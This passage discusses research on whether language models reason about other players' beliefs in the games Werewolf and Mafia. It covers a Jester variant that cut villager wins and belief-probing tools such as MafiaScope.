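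In *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026), the villagers won all 11 ordinary games in which GPT-4.1 played every role. A simple rule, always voting out whoever seemed most suspicious, could have been enough to win these games. Mittal then replaced one villager with a Jester, who wins only by being voted out and so tries to look suspicious. With the Jester, the villagers won only 35% of games. The werewolves also lose if the Jester wins, yet they often helped to vote the Jester out on the first day.

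The drop doesn't measure nested reasoning exactly, because a Jester gives the villagers another way to lose and even perfect players would win less often. The werewolves also don't know who the Jester is, and they benefit when the village votes out an ordinary villager. Still, the villagers' perfect record in the original game didn't show that they understood what other players wanted. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the result doesn't establish how the best current models would play.

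Researchers can learn more by measuring beliefs during the game. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) compares players' beliefs about the accuser and the accused before and after an accusation. A player who trusts every accusation and one who suspects the accuser might cast the same vote, but their beliefs would change differently. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a similar tool, MafiaScope, for the related game Mafia. After each public statement, MafiaScope copies a model's context, as Luo and colleagues did in their guessing game, and uses the copy to ask the model about the other players' roles.

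MafiaScope covers first-order beliefs, such as who a player thinks is in the mafia. Researchers could use the same procedure to ask a werewolf which villagers it thinks suspect it, and then ask the villagers whom they suspect. If the werewolf's answers were accurate and predicted which players it tried to reassure, that would be much better evidence of nested belief than winning the game.
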